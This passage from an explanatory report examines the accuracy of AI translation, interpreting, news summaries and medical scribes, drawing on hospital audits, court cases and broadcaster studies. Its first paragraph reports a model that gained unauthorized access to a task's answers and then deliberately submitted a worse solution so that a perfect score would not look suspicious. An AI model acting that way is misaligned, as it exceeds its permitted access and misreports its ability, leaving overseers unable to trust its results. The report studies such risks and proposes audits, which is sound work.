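Some models have misrepresented their own work without being told to. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos, which describes a model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is closer to deliberate deception than anything in the tests of translators and summarizers. The model's stated reasoning revealed the behavior, but the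 user of an intermediary may see only the output.

The evidence that models favour their own side is less direct. Elasky and colleagues cite research in which AI judges favoured text they had written themselves, which is a reason not to let an intermediary grade its own work. One translation added a purchase on Alibaba's Tmall, but this is a single case and may not reflect bias.

An outsider without access to a summarizer's inner workings could still test whether it favors its maker. She could invent news stories about a faulty product, name the summarizer's maker in half the copies and a competitor in the other half, and count how often the summaries mention the fault. If they mention it 60% of the time for the competitor and 50% for the maker, about 390 summaries of each version would give her an 80% chance of detecting the difference. She would not need to know why the summaries differed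 or decide whether any single summary was slanted.

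## Records from hospitals, courts, newsrooms and government

In everyday use, nobody plants the errors or keeps a list of them, so the evidence comes from audits, in which bilingual people check a sample of an AI's work, and from mistakes that somebody happened to notice.

### How often human interpreters err

The human interpreters that AI is replacing make errors. In *Errors in Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences in Pediatric Encounters*, Flores, Laws and Mayo (2003) recorded 13 visits by Spanish-speaking families to a children's clinic and counted 396 interpreter errors, about 31 per visit. Just over half the errors were omissions, and 63% could have had clinical consequences. Some interpreters were hospital professionals, while others were whoever was available, including an 11-year-old sibling.

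A later study of two emergency departments in Massachusetts found a similar number of errors but rated them less serious. KFF Health News' *Trained Interpreters For Patients With Limited English Can Help Avoid Medical Mishaps* reports 1,884 errors in 57 visits, or 33 per visit, 18% of which had potential consequences. In recordings of routine primary care under near-ideal conditions, only 5% of interpreters' changes were clinically significant, and about a fifth of those helped. The share of errors that matter therefore ranges from 5% to 63%, depending on the interpreters, the visits and how strictly the errors are judged, so any claim that an AI is as good as a human interpreter should specify which human interpreter.

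When the stakes are high, people often use more than one interpreter. In diplomatic meetings, each delegation usually brings its own interpreter, who can also listen to the other side's. In American depositions, a party may hire a check interpreter to monitor the official one and object to errors. The check interpreter hears both the original speech and the interpretation, and works for the side that an error would hurt. A second AI from another developer could do this job if it had access to the original speech.

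Imperial College London reports that hospitals in north-west London do not consistently use professional interpreters when discharging patients, and that many families receive advice about medicines in English or through unverified translation. Without an AI translation, these families may have none.

### Audits of translated hospital instructions

The most careful audit comes from Seattle Children's Hospital. Martos, Fields and colleagues (*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, 2025) divided 34 sets of discharge instructions the hospital had given families into 148 sections. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator each translated the sections into four languages. Other professional translators then scored every section without knowing who or what had translated it. They counted an error as clinically impactful if it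 could delay or impair care or harm the patient.

| Language | Sections with such an error: AI | Sections: professional | Whole instructions with such an error: AI | Whole instructions: professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

The AI did about as well as the professionals in Spanish and much worse in the other three languages. The professional translations also had an impactful error in more than half of the Chinese instructions. Strict scoring may explain some of those errors, since only one translator scored each section and the languages had different scorers. The comparison between AI and professional translations is more reliable because the same person scored both versions.

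The examples in the scoring guide show which errors a family might notice. A warning to expect "changes in poetry" after surgery, where the source had "changes in sensation", would puzzle a reader. But a plan that tells a child with worsening symptoms "I do not feel good" and omits the line about taking rescue medicine still reads normally, so a family might miss the error.

Seattle's results are weak evidence about language models, because the hospital used an older type of translation program. It chose that program partly because its informatics leaders feared that a language model would hallucinate. More recent audits of language models have been more favourable. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026), Spanish-speaking physicians and interpreters judged Claude Sonnet's translations of 100 instructions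 accurate.

*Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026) compared Google Translate and ChatGPT-4o with professional interpreters on 53 real instructions, including their spelling mistakes. Both programs were non-inferior to the professionals in adequacy, meaning and severity of errors in Spanish, Portuguese and Chinese. The blinded raters often mistook machine translations for professional ones.

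"Non-inferior" here means that the average score was no more than half a point lower on a five-point scale. A translator that produced seven perfect translations and ruined the eighth would average half a point below perfect. The study also found no significant difference in the frequency of clinically significant errors, which is more reassuring. Martos and colleagues allowed a gap of only 0.2 points, but the Chinese translations in Seattle would have failed under either limit, because their gaps in meaning and severity were over 0.9. The difference in software probably explains more of the difference in results. The human comparison group also differed, since Seattle used translators and the later study used interpreters, whose usual work is speech.

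Similar results can also look very different depending on whether errors are counted per sentence, per section or per set of instructions. *Beyond translation*, a review of AI interpreting in health care, cites an audit in which ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate translated over 90% of Spanish and Chinese sentences without an important error. For Russian, the figures were about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate. If one sentence in ten contains an error and errors are independent, 34% of four-sentence sections contain at least one, as do 88% of 20-sentence sets of instructions, which a patient has to follow in full.

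Small audits can't rule out rare but harmful errors. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) tested translations of four instructions into Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese. Professional translators found potentially harmful content in some of the Albanian and Portuguese versions by Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate, but in none of the 12 translations by ChatGPT-4. With so few translations, that result would not be surprising even if one in five were harmful. The paper also cites an older test of Google Translate in which accuracy was 94% for Spanish, 67.5% for Farsi and 55% for Armenian.

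Researchers at the University of Colorado compared several automatic scores, which a hospital might prefer to use for monitoring its translations, with clinicians' reviews of Spanish instructions (Lammert, 2026, *Researchers Examine Safety Risks in AI-Generated Translation of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*). The scores often missed wrong medication instructions, dropped warnings and errors of negation. A translation that says "do not take with food" instead of "take with food" can still score acceptably because the two phrases share most of their words.

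All these audits tested translation from English for the patient. Lopez Vera (2026), in *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, cites a systematic review in which AI tools were substantially less accurate when translating into English, particularly from non-European languages. Her article presents no new data, but its main example is plausible. A patient uses an idiom for pressure in the chest, the AI renders it as "discomfort", and the doctor postpones further tests. A human interpreter could have asked what the patient meant. Because the doctor's decisions depend on what the patient says, errors in translation into English may be more dangerous, even though this direction has been audited less.

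### Notes written after the visit

Many doctors now use an AI scribe, which listens to the visit and writes the medical note. The doctor was in the room and can check the note against her memory. *Beyond human ears* cites hallucination rates of around 1% to 3%, though studies define hallucination differently. It also describes notes that recorded examinations that never happened. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products and found omissions in all of them.

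A low error rate can still include serious mistakes. In simulated medication histories, the scribe tested in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* got 46 of 2,160 items wrong, about 2%. Most of the errors were in details such as dates of birth or tablet strengths, but the scribe also recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergy.

Hospitals often rely on the people who use an AI tool to check its output. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians audited their own notes and reported what they found. They considered the scribe safe as long as someone examined each note before filing it. This method probably undercounts omissions, because a clinician who has forgotten something a patient said won't notice that the note leaves it out.

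When the patient speaks another language, the doctor can no longer rely on her memory to check the scribe's account of what the patient said, because she understood only the interpreter. *Beyond Time Saved* notes that most evaluations of scribes have involved mainly English-speaking patients. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. The researchers scripted five visits in Spanish and English with 20 deliberate interpreter errors, had medical students act them out, and played the recordings to two commercial scribes.

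One scribe carried 11 of the 20 errors into its note and the other carried 12. Errors in interpreting the patient's words were much more likely to reach the notes (8 and 10 out of 10) than errors in interpreting the clinician's (3 and 2 out of 10). But a scribe processes speech in both languages and can sometimes correct the interpreter's errors. When the interpreter left out a child's wheezing, one scribe included it in the note, presumably from the original Spanish.

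The notes concealed two of the errors. In one visit, the doctor asked about black stools or bright red blood, and the interpreter asked only about the blood. The patient said no, and both notes recorded that the patient had neither. In another, the doctor said to take Tylenol every six hours, and the interpreter told the patient every four. Both notes said six. Rabotin and colleagues reasonably count this as an error that did not spread, since the note matches the doctor's words. But anyone reviewing the file later would conclude that the patient had received the right instruction.

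The percentages are rough because they come from 20 scripted errors and software from August 2025. The Tylenol case doesn't depend on them, though, and it shows that a record of what one party said isn't evidence of what the other party heard.

### Live interpreting and the rule on human review

Hospitals are now moving from using translation tools for written instructions to using them for conversation. St James's Hospital in Dublin booked interpreters 9,382 times in 2025, most often for Ukrainian. In July 2026, the hospital asked technology companies for quotations for a tool to use in urgent situations and for short questions about medical history (Mc Donagh, 2026, *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters*). It listed the quality of medical translation as an essential requirement.

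*Lost in translation*, an *Irish Times* column (Emerson, 2026), argues that if AI translation can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places. The inference is less secure than it sounds because, although an emergency department is a hard place to work, patients there can point to where it hurts, and staff can examine them and ask again. Someone who sends a translated letter to a government office has none of these ways to catch a mistake.

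*Beyond translation* notes that even imperfect AI interpreting often reassures patients, so a hospital would learn little about a tool's faithfulness by surveying patients and staff about their satisfaction. A better trial would record a sample of conversations, with consent, and have bilingual reviewers compare what each person said with what the other heard.

Monash Health in Melbourne, where 45% of patients speak a language other than English at home, is trialling live translation in ten languages. *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the health service is developing and evaluating the tool with Heidi, the company behind it. Working together is a sensible way to build the product, but Heidi has an obvious interest in how the evaluation turns out.

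U.S. federal rules under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act require a qualified human translator to review some machine translations. According to Martos and colleagues, the requirement applies when accuracy is essential, when the text is complex or technical, or when the text is critical to a patient's rights or access to care. Discharge instructions seem to meet all three conditions. Wu and colleagues still described the requirement as part of the law in April 2026.

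The rule gives the patient something close to a check interpreter for documents, since the reviewer sees both the source and the translation. But it adds delay. Martos and colleagues say that professional translation usually takes several days, and 90 to 120 minutes even in exceptional circumstances. Reviewing a draft should be quicker than translating from scratch, but a patient who is ready to go home may still not wait for it. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in that language.

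Review cannot protect a live conversation in the same way, because the patient has already answered by the time anyone compares the two versions. Speech can either be checked by a qualified person who is present or be checked afterwards from a recording.

### Police stops and a witness's letter

Court records preserve an exchange in unusual detail, but only because someone had a reason to contest it. The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026), a blog post by an interpreter, describes several cases. Its author has a professional interest in the subject and picked the worst examples, so the post helps show how errors came to light but not how common they are.

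In September 2017, a Kansas state trooper stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora, who spoke very little English, and used Google Translate on a laptop to ask whether he could search the car. The Spanish translation, "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", is closer to "Can I look for the car?" Cruz-Zamora said yes, and the trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. One of the professional interpreters who later examined the exchange testified that the translation did not adequately convey the question. In June 2018, a federal court excluded the evidence because the consent had not been clear enough.

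Back-translation would have helped here, unlike with the doctor's question about drugs. Google Translate turned the Spanish back into "Can I find the car?", which might have made the trooper hesitate.

Noticing that a translation is bad doesn't help if the person who notices has a reason to continue. During a Pennsylvania traffic stop in December 2018, a trooper and a Spanish-speaking driver, Vismani Canales Carmenates, passed a phone with a translation program back and forth. The program's failures were obvious at the roadside. It left some of the driver's long answers untranslated and turned another into nonsense about a bear, a girl and a suitcase. The trooper carried on and obtained what he took to be consent, although he had professionally translated consent forms in his car. A court excluded the evidence, and an appeal court upheld that decision in December 2021.

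In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker in the West Bank because of a mistranslated Facebook post. He had posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer, with an Arabic caption that meant "good morning". Facebook's automatic translation turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew. Attackers had used bulldozers before, so the picture seemed to confirm the caption, which made the mistake harder to notice. Police questioned him for several hours before they learned of the mistake and released him. According to contemporary reports, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the original before the arrest, though it would have taken one only a few seconds.

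An asylum appeal in the United Kingdom shows that a court may not know that an AI was involved. Lee (2026) quotes the tribunal's decision of 5 October 2026 in *AA v SOSHD*. A witness, YR, had supplied a letter in English certifying that the appellant was a member of the Muslim Brotherhood in Egypt. At the hearing, YR first said that someone had helped him write it and that his daughter had translated it. The judge noticed that the letter ended with an offer to adapt it, perhaps with "notarization language, or more neutral wording". When the judge asked about AI, YR said he had written the letter in Arabic, used ChatGPT to translate it and had his daughter compare the two versions. The appellant's solicitors had filed the letter without noticing the offer.

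The judge detected the use of ChatGPT only because someone had forgotten to delete a line, and he did not identify a mistranslation. The opposing representative argued that YR's evidence went further than the appellant's own account, but not that the translation made the letter less reliable. A discrepancy like that could arise because the witness exaggerated or because the translation strengthened his words, and a neutral translator could find out by comparing the letter with the Arabic. The daughter had made that comparison, but for the witness's side. ChatGPT's offer of more neutral wording also suggests that it would adjust the tone of a witness's evidence, which a court interpreter must not do.

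Pressure to save money will probably lead to more such cases. Murphy (2026), in *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money*, reports that the Irish courts spend about €4 million a year on translation and interpreting. Other courts are short of interpreters. Austin (2026), in *Court Interpreter Shortages Leave Defendants Waiting for Justice*, counts fewer than 30 full-time court interpreters in all of Cook County, which includes Chicago.

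### News, transcripts and consultations

A news organization can catch a distortion more easily than most sources because it can see what an AI publishes in its name. In December 2024, an Apple feature that condensed phone notifications showed users a summary under the BBC's name that falsely said Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained, and about a month later Apple suspended the feature for news apps.

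The Japanese public broadcaster NHK ran an AI subtitle service that relied on Google Translate. In February 2025, the subtitles mistranslated the name of the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. The Professional Interpreter reports that NHK discontinued the service. This one error led to the decision, probably because so many viewers knew the correct name.

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and assessed about 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or wrong attributions, appeared in 31%, and major accuracy problems in 20%.

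The 45% includes accurate answers with poor citations, so it is not a rate of false answers. The judges worked for organizations that compete with AI assistants for readers, and the products have changed since mid-2025. But the judges were journalists who knew what their own organizations had published, so they were well placed to recognize a wrong attribution.

Government bodies more often check their own tools. Ireland's Courts Service tested an AI system that transcribes hearings, and TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026) reports 585 wrong words among more than 30,000 that people checked by hand. The Courts Service puts the error rate at 2.2%, although those figures imply slightly less than 2%. Poor audio caused more trouble than strong accents. At 130 words a minute, a five-hour sitting contains about 39,000 words, so a rate of 2.2% would mean more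 than 800 errors. Every error counts equally in that rate, whether the missing word is "not" or "well".

The Courts Service intends the transcript to help judges and staff find the right moment in a hearing, and it will tell them to check the audio before relying on the text. This safeguard works because they understand the language being spoken. A judge who does not speak Ukrainian could not check an AI interpreter by listening to a recording of a witness speaking it.

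Consult, a UK government tool, sorts consultation responses into themes, a task closer to the minister's summary. In its first live use, in 2025, it processed more than 2,000 responses to Scottish proposals on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The government reported that its themes were nearly identical to those found by officials who read the responses. This is good evidence that the tool recognizes the main themes, but weaker evidence about how it handles rare points. It can also put a response such as the clinic's under the right theme but omit its condition.

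### Why recorded cases don't give a rate

If the cars in Kansas and Pennsylvania had contained no drugs, the drivers would have gone on their way and nobody would have examined the Spanish. Roughly,

recorded cases = uses × distortion rate × chance that someone notices and reports a distortion.

Recorded cases can't show how common distortions are unless we also know how often people report them. Ten cases from a million conversations could mean that 10,000 conversations (1%) contained a distortion and people reported one in 1,000, or that 100 (0.01%) did and people reported one in ten.

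How likely a distortion is to be reported also depends on its kind. People notice nonsense, a wrong name in a territorial dispute, a false report of a suicide, or an error that gives a defendant's lawyer an argument. But if a translation omits a side effect and the patient recovers more slowly as a result, nobody has a reason to check it. None of the cases above centers on an omission like this, yet omissions were the most common type of error in the clinic recordings of 2003.

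Audits avoid this problem because reviewers check every section in the sample, whether or not anyone complained. But the audits have mostly covered short documents in a few languages, while the cases include a roadside conversation, a social media post and a letter to a tribunal.

None of these cases is evidence that an AI distorted a message in its own or its maker's interest. Facebook gained nothing from the false threat and had to apologize. The vague question in Kansas helped the police, who had chosen the tool, but the program would presumably have made the same mistake for a tourist. This is only weak reassurance, because people usually have no reason to report a distortion that serves their interests.

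*Beyond human ears* mentions AI medical scribes that invented diagnoses. Where insurers pay more for sicker patients, an invented diagnosis can raise the clinic's income and make the scribe more attractive to buy. One such error would prove little, but auditors could count how many errors raise the payment and how many lower it. The Seattle scorers rated how much harm each translation error might do. Scorers of medical notes could also record who would gain from each error, with little extra work.
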